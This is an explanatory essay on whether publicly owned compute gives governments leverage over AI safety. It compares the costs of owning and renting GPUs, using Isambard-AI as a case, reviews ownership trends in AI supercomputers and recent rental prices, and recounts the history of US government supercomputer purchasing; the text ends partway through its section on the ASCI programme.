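# Does publicly owned compute give governments real leverage over AI safety?

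## What public compute is and what leverage would mean

Public compute is computing power that governments pay for and make available to chosen users. Governments have paid for scientific supercomputers for decades, to forecast the weather, model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons, and many now pay for artificial intelligence (AI) chips too. A government can buy machines, which it then has to house, power, staff and eventually replace, or it can rent time on a company's machines.

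*Computing Commons*, a study by Davies and Vipra (2025) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses "public compute" to mean any scheme in which public funds give particular groups access to compute, from a national laboratory's supercomputer to a voucher for a private cloud service. Publicly owned compute is a narrower category, limited to machines bought with public money and held by a government body, a national laboratory or a publicly funded university. Some campaigners think the difference matters a great deal. Common Wealth, a think tank that Davies and Vipra cite, wants AI itself in public ownership so that the public can decide how it develops. For AI safety, the claim would be that ownership gives the state leverage, meaning an ability it would otherwise lack to do something about safety or to change what a developer does.

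### Chips, training and weights

Compute for AI comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The largest AI systems need thousands of GPUs in one data centre, wired together to work as a single machine. This capacity is usually shared out and priced in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A machine with 1,000 GPUs can supply about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, and its utilisation is the share of those hours that people use.

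An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one. To compare machines of different ages, analysts convert their capacity to H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia GPU. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. In training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions on a vast body of data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per question. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that most AI compute goes to inference, because popular models serve so many people. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it a little further on new data. This takes a small fraction of the compute used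 in the original training, but it can still change how the model behaves, sometimes making it less safe.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, study its inner workings and alter it. The weights of an open-weight model are free for anyone to download. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, usually in data centres owned by the developer or a cloud company, and outsiders send it questions over the internet. A government therefore cannot run a closed model on its own GPUs, however many it has, unless the developer hands over the weights. It can test the model through the developer's interface, and it needs no GPUs to do so.

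### From owning to renting

Between a machine that the state runs itself and a voucher for somebody else's lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the hardware | What the state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| State-run machine | A government body or national laboratory | Who gets time, for what work, under what security |
| State-funded university machine | A university | Much the same, but through the conditions of the grant |
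| Machine shared with a vendor | Government and company together | Whatever the agreement gives it, such as a share of the hours |
| Reserved private capacity | A company | Which users fill the reserved chips, until the reservation ends |
| Cloud contract | A company | How much to buy and what to run, within the provider's terms |
| Credits or vouchers | A company | Who is eligible and how much each user gets |

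The US Department of Energy is at the owning end. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes its INCITE programme, which gives researchers time on the department's own supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. British examples of the university arrangement include the ARCHER machines at Edinburgh and the newer Isambard-AI at Bristol. India is near the renting end. Approved researchers, non-profits and public bodies there choose the chips or cloud service they want, and the government subsidises the bill. Many programmes mix owning and renting. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, for instance, combines time on government machines with cloud credits that companies donate.

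Renting is quicker to set up. Sastry and colleagues note that credits need no new institution and use the cloud companies' existing expertise, though they can also strengthen the largest of those companies. Davies and Vipra add that vouchers leave some of the financial risk with others and spare governments from choosing hardware years ahead. But renting gives public institutions less control over the infrastructure and what people build with it. That loss of control matters more when the provider is foreign. Sastry and colleagues argue that foreign-controlled data centres expose their users to price rises, espionage and political interference. A French ministry that rents from Microsoft therefore takes on a risk that an American one does not.

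### The Ada Lovelace Institute's four families

Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four families by type of provision and list what they think each is good for. They drew on documents, two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, so the lists are informed judgement rather than measured results.

General-purpose direct provision means large public machines for many kinds of science, such as the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and those of EuroHPC, the shared European programme. It suits scientific research, smaller businesses, and critical state uses such as military communications. The risk is choosing the wrong hardware. Some in the field now think the designers of Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer were wrong to use only general-purpose processors (CPUs), which handle AI badly.

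AI-focused direct provision means supplying machines full of GPUs, and Isambard-AI is the model case. Davies and Vipra recommend it for supporting AI research and the domestic AI industry, sovereignty over AI, and shaping the market. They also warn that demand is hard to forecast and that much of the money goes to chip companies that already dominate.

Decentralised provision spreads public support over many small facilities, which may be public or private. China has a network of city-owned data centres, and India's Open Cloud Compute links small private ones. This approach is good for shaping markets and supporting a domestic computing industry, but nobody has yet shown that it works at national scale with very large investments.

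Market-based provision covers vouchers, credits and subsidies. It can help scientific researchers and AI companies, especially small ones, but it can also end up subsidizing incumbents. Davies and Vipra argue that it cannot create sovereignty by itself.

AI safety research appears by name only under AI-focused direct provision. This supports building machines only weakly, because safety researchers can also use vouchers. The families are also a weaker guide to ownership than their names suggest. Davies and Vipra file the NAIRR under direct provision, although by their own figures its pilot drew $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from private contributors.

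### What a state may want from compute

Governments interested in AI safety may want to evaluate models, govern the companies that develop them, or provide compute to safety researchers. These aims require different amounts of compute, and they also differ in what else they require.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A tester runs the model through many tasks, so the computing cost is mainly for inference, with some fine-tuning if the tester wants to know what a modified copy could do. All of this costs far less than training the model. With a closed model, the developer can supply compute along with access, and what the tester lacks is permission, information and skilled staff. Testers don't need permission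 to evaluate an open-weight model, but they have to find the chips to run it.

Governing developers is a broader aim. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, divide it into three capacities:

- **Visibility** is the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI.
- **Allocation** is the ability to influence who builds which AI systems, and when.
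- **Enforcement** is the ability to make developers comply with rules and standards, and to respond when they break them.

They argue that compute is well suited to all of these because large clusters are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the chips.

Most of the measures discussed under visibility and enforcement work on private machines. For example, an American executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but while it was in force the government needed only legal authority and people to read the reports, not chips of its own. Cloud companies could likewise enforce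 rules by refusing a large job until the customer submits audit results. More speculative ideas include chips that stop working when a licence lapses. Researchers disagree about whether owning the hardware, or the land under it, would make such regulation any easier.

Public machines matter most directly for allocation. Sastry and colleagues describe government investment in AI supercomputers, and the sharing out of time on them, as perhaps the standard examples of allocation today. The owner of a supercomputer decides whose projects run, and can favour defensive or safety work. This power reaches only those who want the time, so a company with a million chips of its own loses nothing if it is refused. Sastry and colleagues also call allocation a blunt tool, because officials have to know in advance which projects will do good or harm.

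They also sketch a far stronger form, a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and then release them at a pace that safety work could match. Owning such a reserve would give a state real power over developers. It would also require enormous sums up front, tie up chips that lose value every year, and concentrate a great deal of power in whoever ran the reserve. The nineteen writers disagree widely about which of their paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

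Supplying researchers is the most familiar use of public compute. Academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and only 10% in 2023, according to an earlier count cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Academics can rent chips, but renting more than a few thousand, even for a short time, can cost more than they can afford, so they work on smaller models. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups want only a small cluster of GPUs, together with software and someone to help them use it. Both accounts can be true if most safety projects are small and a few are very large. A programme that hands out credits in small amounts would then have more trouble serving the large ones.

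### A test for leverage

A government can use a public supercomputer for excellent safety research and still gain no new leverage. Two questions help separate what the computer contributed from what the government could have had without it.

If the state could achieve the same result without public compute, the credit belongs to something else, such as a statute, a contract, a developer's goodwill or a team of good testers. The reporting rules of 2023 are a clear example, as is a test of a closed model that the developer runs on its own chips at the government's request.

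Owning compute gives a government leverage only where renting it would have failed. Suppose an agency wants to find out whether a new open-weight model can break into computer networks. If it can rent the chips it needs, perhaps for a few weeks, its leverage comes from spending on compute, not from owning it. Renting might fail because the provider's terms forbid the experiment, no company has chips to spare when the agency needs them, or a foreign government can cut off the service. It might also fail because a developer agrees to place its weights on a machine inside a national laboratory but refuses to place them in a competitor's cloud.

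Publicly owned compute must be compared with what the same money could otherwise buy. A government that spends several hundred million on a supercomputer could instead have rented GPU-hours and hired people to use them, and Sastry and colleagues caution that extra compute achieves little without such people. Nobody can observe the results of the option a government did not choose, so an answer usually rests on the terms of agreements, on prices, and on what similar bodies achieved with other arrangements.

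### Who owns the machines

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, an American government machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. By March 2025 the largest known was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000. Pilz and colleagues traced this shift in ownership. They used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources to assemble a dataset of 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, with 225 older ones for comparison. To qualify, a system had to stand on a single campus, use chips suited to training AI, and start up with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

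The share of total performance owned by companies rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership, a category that includes private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

These figures come from a dataset that holds only 10 to 20% of all the capacity that fits the definition, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and a single new entry can move the totals noticeably. The true public share was probably below 15%, because governments announce their supercomputers while companies often keep quiet about theirs.

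Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, calculates that the total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year in this period, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest public system in March 2025 and had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues explain that governments tend to build a few machines for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to serve millions of users as well as train models.

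Private growth has continued since. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by November 2026 the record holder was Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first machine. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These newer estimates are broken down by company and have no separate category for governments, with the American national laboratories included under "Other", so they do not directly update the 15% figure.

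Governments have meanwhile announced many AI infrastructure projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Few of them necessarily involve public ownership. Projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the machines.

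The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, can make governments' share of AI compute look larger than it is. National centres and laboratories held the top five places in November 2026, with China's LineShine first and El Capitan second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But entry is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test. It uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters much less to AI developers than to physicists. The same list had only 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in the ranking's history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

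Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). El Capitan, at 22% of Colossus, is equivalent to something like 44,000 H100s, roughly a fortieth of OpenAI's total. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They have built frontier models on chips rented from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others.

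## What owning and renting cost when chips age and sit idle

The simplest reason for a government to buy chips instead of renting them would be that owning is cheaper. Whether owning is cheaper depends on how much people use the chips, how long the chips stay useful, and how rental prices change in the meantime.

An owner pays for a machine whether or not anyone is using it, while a customer who rents by the hour pays only for the hours it needs. To compare them, divide the owner's whole bill by the GPU-hours that people actually use:

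cost per used GPU-hour = (purchase price − resale value + running costs) ÷ (chips × 8,760 × years × utilisation)

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and utilisation is a fraction between 0 and 1. The bill barely changes when chips sit idle, so halving utilisation roughly doubles the cost of each used hour. Setting this cost equal to the rental price gives the utilisation at which owning and renting cost the same:

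break-even utilisation = (purchase price − resale value + running costs) ÷ (chips × 8,760 × years × rental price)

Owning is cheaper above that level and renting is cheaper below it.

### A machine the size of Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Over five years they can supply about 238.6 million GPU-hours.

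Isambard-AI's cost is harder to pin down, but a total of about £300 million looks somewhat more likely than £225 million. Computer Weekly reports £225 million of government funding. That might pay for everything, since the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* cover hardware, installation, site work and five years of utilities, security and staff, though they give no sum. But TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* (2025) puts the cost of building the machine at £225 million and adds roughly £75 million for running it over five years. The UK government also expects to have invested more than £350 million by 2030 in Isambard-AI and Dawn, a Cambridge machine with less than a fifth as many chips. If Isambard-AI accounted for only £225 million of that, Dawn would have cost at least £125 million, which seems high for a machine that size.

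At £225 million, with no resale value, a GPU-hour costs £0.94 if people use every hour and £1.89 if they use half. At £300 million, the figures are £1.26 and £2.51. The break-even point then depends on the rental price, here starting at £2 an hour:

| Rental price over five years | Break-even at £225 million | Break-even at £300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at £2 | 47% | 63% |
| Falls 20% a year | 70% | 93% |
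| Rises 20% a year | 32% | 42% |

When rental prices fall by 20% a year, the renter pays £1.34 an hour on average, and the owner has to keep its machine much busier to match that. When they rise by 20% a year, the renter pays £2.98 an hour on average. The owner avoids most of that increase because it has already bought its chips, though its electricity may also become more expensive.

How long the machine lasts matters about as much. Suppose it costs £15 million a year to run, as TechFinitive's estimate implies. If Bristol retired it after three years, each hour would have cost £1.89 at full use, and the machine would have had to be in use 94% of the time to break even with renting at a steady £2. The grant has an option for a sixth year, which would lower the hourly cost to £1.10 and the break-even level of use to 55%.

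Delays also shorten that life. Under the University of Bristol's grant terms, the complete machine was expected by the end of September 2024, with research starting that December. The full system opened in mid-2025. This was still quick, since the project took 18 months and such projects normally take three to five years. But if the funding stops in December 2029, as originally planned, the complete machine will have been in service for about four and a half years, and each hour will cost 11% more than in the five-year example.

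A buyer pays most of the money at the start, while a renter spreads it out, so discounting later payments at 3.5% a year raises the break-even point from 47% to about 51%. If Bristol could sell the machine for £45 million after five years, the resale value would lower the break-even point from 47% to 38%.

The formula also assumes that the renter pays nothing for idle time, which is true only of on-demand rental. Under a one-year or five-year contract, the customer pays for every hour, used or not. The contract price should then be compared with the owner's cost at full use, £0.94 or £1.26, because both the renter and the owner pay for idle hours. A government that wanted thousands of linked chips for several years would probably have to sign such a contract. Companies can also commit to more capacity than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t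 Need* reports that brokers have seen AI start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity they had committed to rent.

### How long a chip stays useful

Most AI chips lose their value long before they break, because newer ones perform better. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips grew at the same rate, so the supercomputers' total performance rose by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, a supercomputer that led the world when it opened would have about 1% of the leader's performance five years later. Energy efficiency improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.34 a year, but at that rate a new machine can still do the same work on less than a quarter of the electricity after five years.

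According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A public machine of fixed size therefore quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's compute, even if its staff maintain it perfectly.

That matters a lot to anyone hoping to train a frontier model, but much less to someone testing a small one. For small tests, the owner need only consider running costs, because the purchase price is already spent. An old supercomputer can therefore be worth running even when it would no longer be worth buying. If Isambard-AI costs £15 million a year to run, each GPU-hour costs about 31p at full use and 63p at half use. It makes sense to keep the machine on until renting equivalent computing power costs less than running it.

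Cloud companies have to estimate in their accounts how long their chips will last. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of an asset over its expected life, so $12 billion of chips costs $2 billion a year over six years but $4 billion a year over three. Assuming a longer life raises the profits a company reports today. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bets against companies he thinks are overvalued, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that they were assuming lives of five or six years while Nvidia was releasing a new chip design roughly every year.

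Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes the dispute over how long AI chips last. An unnamed Google architect had suggested in 2024 that a data-centre GPU lasts only one to three years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, answered Burry that A100 chips sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. When a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, immediately rebooked them at 95% of the original price. In August 2026 it disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

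Nvidia and CoreWeave both benefit when investors believe that old chips hold their value, and CoreWeave has no reason to advertise its worst contracts. Still, a signed contract to use a 2020 chip until 2029 is better evidence than a forecast. Public bodies need to know whether anybody will want the chips in year five, because this determines both the resale value and the number of years to put into the formula. They can leave the accounting argument unsettled, since depreciation schedules don't change their cash costs.

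### Rental prices since 2023

Until late 2025, the evidence favoured the sceptics. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys buyers and sellers about prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell by about 20% a year, the same rate as in the falling-price example above. A broader index, which mixes contract and on-demand prices, fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025.

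The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the business had expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, became widely available. But AI agents and open-weight models had increased demand. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, server makers had raised their prices by even more, and some operators put off building new clusters. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 older GPUs had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

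SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from an active market, but prices elsewhere moved the same way. On Ornn, a trading platform for compute, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) adds that the price swung between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within those 30 days.

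The market cooled again in November. SpaceX cut the rent on its smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to *AI*, a newsletter post based on press reports (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5, or 23% below the going rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The excess may grow, since JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Even so, SpaceX's $5 price is higher than the $4.56 that an H200 rented for on Ornn in early September.

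These swings change the answer for a machine like Isambard-AI. Each GH200 contains an H100 GPU, so H100 prices are a reasonable stand-in. (The GH200 itself is rarely on offer. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has one at $2.29, on a page that also lists an H100 for under 16 cents, so it would be unwise to lean on it.) At the exchange rate TechFinitive used, £225 million is about $300 million, and the break-even points are as follows if each price were to hold for five years:

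| H100 rental price per hour | Break-even at £225 million | Break-even at £300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 74% | 99% |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 53% | 71% |
| $2.69 (Ornn, August 2026) | 47% | 62% |
| $3.28 (Ornn, September 2026) | 38% | 51% |

The two contract prices make renting look cheaper than it is, because the table assumes the renter uses every hour it pays for. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said in a University of Bristol announcement that Isambard-AI would add capacity more cost-efficiently than commercial alternatives. At September 2026 prices, he would be right even if the machine sat idle almost half the time, but at October 2025 prices and the higher cost estimate, it would have had to run almost without a break for him to be right.

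The shortage has probably not stopped chips from losing value as they age. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post publicly. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released in 2024 or later, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, which makes the exact figures less reliable. But the pattern suggests that scarcity supported prices for chips a few years old and did little for the generation before them. Isambard-AI's chips will be in that older group's position by the end of the decade.

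For a public body, the events of early 2026 may matter more than the average price. An agency that needed a few hundred GPUs that March and had neither a machine nor a contract might not have found them, which is one of the few ways renting can fail outright. Buying would have protected the agency, but so would a three-year rental contract signed in 2024, which would have kept the chips available at the old price. The contract would also have left the agency paying for idle hours and stuck with ageing hardware, much as if it had bought the chips.

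### Earlier comparisons with commercial clouds

Older American studies found a much larger advantage for public machines. The Department of Energy spent $32 million on the Magellan project to find out whether commercial clouds could take over some of its scientific computing. Staff at Argonne National Laboratory and at NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, built test clouds, ran scientific programs on them and on Amazon's service, and compared the costs. *The Magellan Report on Cloud Computing for Science* (Yelick, Coghlan and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the department's centres were typically three to seven times cheaper than commercial providers.

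Their explanation was largely about utilisation. Clouds save money by sharing machines among many customers so that they are rarely idle, but the department's centres already shared theirs among thousands of scientists and kept them busy. Performance also mattered, because programs whose processors constantly exchange data ran badly on the cloud networks of the time, so an hour of cloud computing could be cheap but produce very little scientific work.

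Ten years later, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, did a similar calculation for AI research. It compared the estimated cost of Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, with the cost of renting comparable Nvidia chips from Amazon for five years. Renting came out at about 7.5 times the cost under constant use and 2.8 times when demand fluctuated heavily. By the formula, a ratio of 7.5 at full use means a break-even utilisation of 13%, so a government could manage its machine quite badly and still save money by owning it.

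The gap today is much narrower. For a machine like Isambard-AI, the rental prices in the table above are between 1.0 and 2.6 times the owner's cost at full use. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the Stanford comparison used one very large cloud company's prices, while the SemiAnalysis contract figures reflect what customers negotiate with many companies. The market has also changed. Specialist companies that rent out little except GPUs now compete with Amazon and Microsoft, and they offer clusters with fast links between the chips, which removes much of the performance problem that the Magellan team ran into. Public buyers pay the same Nvidia prices as everyone else. The older ratios describe a different market, so they are not a good reason to build a public AI supercomputer now.

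### China's idle data centres

China shows how far utilisation can fall when governments build first and look for users afterwards. Local authorities, state telecoms companies and private investors rushed into AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared. Chen (2025), in *MIT Technology Review*, counted more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, at least 150 of which were finished by the end of 2024. She cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing power was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of 20 to 30%. Neither figure comes from a published audit, but they agree closely.

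If Isambard-AI ran at 25% utilisation, each GPU-hour used would cost £3.77 on the lower estimate and £5.03 on the higher one, well above any H100 price in the table.

Chinese local officials wanted growth and approved data centres without firm customers, and many of the investors had no experience of running one. They built the centres for training large models just as most Chinese companies were giving up on training their own and turning to open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. These companies needed inference, which works best near big cities because it has to answer users quickly, but many of the new sites were in remote western provinces with cheap electricity. The chips were also hard to pool, because software written for Nvidia's GPUs does not run unchanged on Huawei's.

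Beijing responded by slowing construction and trying to sell the surplus. According to Reuters, China's planning agency reviewed the sector and began asking developers of new projects for evidence of power supply and expected use. Developers or officials cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The industry ministry was also working with the three state telecoms companies on a national network that would let customers anywhere buy spare capacity, and aimed to connect the public data centres by 2028. Such a network can help with work that tolerates delay, but it doesn't shorten the distance between remote data centres and users in cities such as Shanghai.

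These utilisation figures predate the worldwide surge in demand for chips in early 2026, which may well have brought customers to some of the idle machines. The Chinese case also doesn't prove that public ownership causes waste, because private investors made the same bets on the same sites.

### What utilisation leaves out

A government that had learned from China might tell its supercomputer centre to keep the machine full. The centre could easily do so, because time on a public machine is usually free or heavily subsidised and someone nearly always wants more. That demand is weak evidence that the work is worth its cost. Utilisation figures can also overstate how busy the chips are, because many centres count a GPU as in use once a job has reserved it, even if a badly written program leaves it waiting for data.

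Full machines also make people wait. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average length of a job, where u is utilisation. That is one job length at 50% utilisation, four at 80% and nineteen at 95%. Waits are shorter on a large cluster running many small jobs, but they still climb steeply as the cluster fills up. The delay hardly matters for climate simulations, but an agency that has a week to test a model before its release needs either spare capacity or the right to run its jobs ahead of others. Spare capacity lowers utilisation and raises the cost of every used hour.

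The University of Bristol's grant terms list research on frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", among the purposes of Isambard-AI, alongside work by universities, non-profits and public bodies. Suppose the machine ran at 80% for five years and safety research took a tenth of the used time. Safety research would then get about 19 million GPU-hours, which a government could rent at £2 each for £38 million. The other nine-tenths might go to medicine or materials science good enough to justify the rest of the £225 million bill. But a government that wanted only the safety research could have rented the computing time for it for about a sixth of that bill, provided that someone was willing to rent it the chips.

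## US government supercomputer purchases since the 1960s

A government may also buy computers to influence the companies that make them. For several decades the US government was the supercomputer industry's most important customer. Its weapons designers and codebreakers helped bring about machines that few commercial buyers were asking for.

### When the government was the main customer

Defence customers bought all 39 of the first American computers to go into volume production, the ERA 1103 and the IBM 701, according to *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study by the US National Research Council. In the late 1950s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for computers about ten times faster than anything on sale. IBM's machine, Stretch, was a commercial disappointment, but IBM reused many of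 its ideas, including the 8-bit byte, in the System/360 computers it sold to businesses.

Control Data Corporation (CDC) then became the leading maker of the fastest computers. Its CDC 6600, designed by Seymour Cray, was almost ten times faster than any earlier computer and cost $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 operator console and quadrant*. Livermore received one in 1964. Bell's *Supercomputers* (2015) treats that delivery as the start of thirty years in which Cray's designs defined the field. Cray left CDC in 1972 to found Cray Research, which shipped its first machine, the Cray-1, to Los Alamos in 1976.

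Weapons laboratories were unusually useful first customers for new supercomputers. Commercial buyers wanted ready-made software, but the laboratories wrote their own because their programs were secret and changed often. Department of Energy officials described this in a memo included in the CIA's *Supercomputers* (1983), a file of briefing papers. They wrote that since the 1950s one of the department's laboratories had taken the first unit, or one of the first, of nearly every new large computer, and that the machines came with hardly any usable software. Some of the laboratories' software later reached other buyers and made the computers easier to sell. Livermore's DYNA3D, for instance, simulated underground nuclear tests, and its commercial successor simulates car crashes.

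The same file contains a partial list of Cray-1s and comparable machines that customers had installed or ordered. Government bodies accounted for 26 of the 42 in the United States, or 62%, including 11 for weapons research. The Department of Energy separately estimated that the government had "purchased or leased" more than half of those in service. Leases also brought manufacturers business, so the government's influence came more from its orders than from owning the machines.

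Because the government was such a large customer, officials also learned about the companies' plans. In the 1980s a federal coordinating committee, FCCSET, visited Cray Research and ETA Systems, an offshoot of CDC, and both showed it confidential performance goals for their next machines. The government got this access, which Sastry and colleagues would call visibility, without a reporting law.

But demand alone did not produce the machines the laboratories wanted. In 1983, major Department of Energy programmes needed at least a 200-fold increase in computing power by the end of the decade, and American manufacturers were on schedule to deliver far less. The NSA expected machines 25 times as fast as a Cray-1 by the late 1980s. Developing a new generation cost $50 million to $100 million, while estimates of the whole market ranged from $100 million to $170 million a year, and most large computer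 companies stayed out. The government therefore had a lot of influence over two specialist suppliers but little over other computer companies.

MacKenzie's *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* (1991) concludes that the two laboratories did much to define a supercomputer as the fastest possible machine for scientific arithmetic, but had much less effect on the details of its design. Staff within a laboratory did not always agree on what they needed. Cameron's *Purchasing Power* (2017) describes a search at Los Alamos in the mid-1960s in which computing experts and users argued over what kind of machine to buy.

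The government had more trouble when it paid for a radical design. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded ILLIAC IV, a University of Illinois computer in which many processors would work in step. *LA, LLNL, and Supercomputing* quotes MacKenzie's account that suppliers failed to produce the chips, and that protests and a fire-bombing disrupted the campus in 1970. The engineers completed only 64 of the 256 planned processors. Still, much of the technology for vector processing, in which one instruction works through a list of numbers, came out of the project, and the Cray-1 made it a commercial success.

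### How cheap processors weakened the government's position

The federal government funded perhaps 60% of research and development at American computer hardware companies in the 1950s. That share fell to 22% in 1975, 6% in 1990 and 0.4% in 1997, according to Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*. Statisticians may have reclassified IBM from hardware to software in the 1990s, which would distort the later figures, but Flamm doubts that this explains the whole drop. Commercial buyers were already driving the industry by the mid-1970s, except in the market for the most powerful computers.

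In the 1990s the top of the market also shifted to machines built from thousands of ordinary microprocessors. These could do the same arithmetic as machines with specially designed processors for roughly a tenth of the price, as long as the program did not require the processors to exchange data constantly. Makers of ordinary microprocessors spread their costs over a mass market, whereas a company that designed a special processor for supercomputers could hope to sell it in hundreds of machines at most. Programmers found the new machines hard to use, and many still did a decade later.

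Government money helped bring about this change. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on AI, electronics and new kinds of parallel computer. Most of the start-ups it backed went bankrupt or sold themselves to other companies. Flamm thinks this very expensive programme achieved almost nothing. The National Research Council judges it more favourably in a historical chapter that draws on later work by Flamm. The council says larger American companies hired engineers from the failed firms, learned from their mistakes and came to dominate the market for parallel machines.

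If the more favorable account is right, DARPA also hurt the specialist suppliers that the weapons laboratories had relied on. Cray's share of total performance in the TOP500 ranking fell from about a third in 1993 to 2% in 2004. IBM had no machines on the 1993 list but accounted for more than half of total performance by 2004.

### What ASCI bought and what it paid companies to develop

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Its weapons scientists then had to judge from simulations whether ageing warheads would still work, and in 1995 the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to provide the computers. According to the National Research Council, ASCI bought supercomputers aggressively and also ran a programme, PathForward, to speed up development of the technology behind them.

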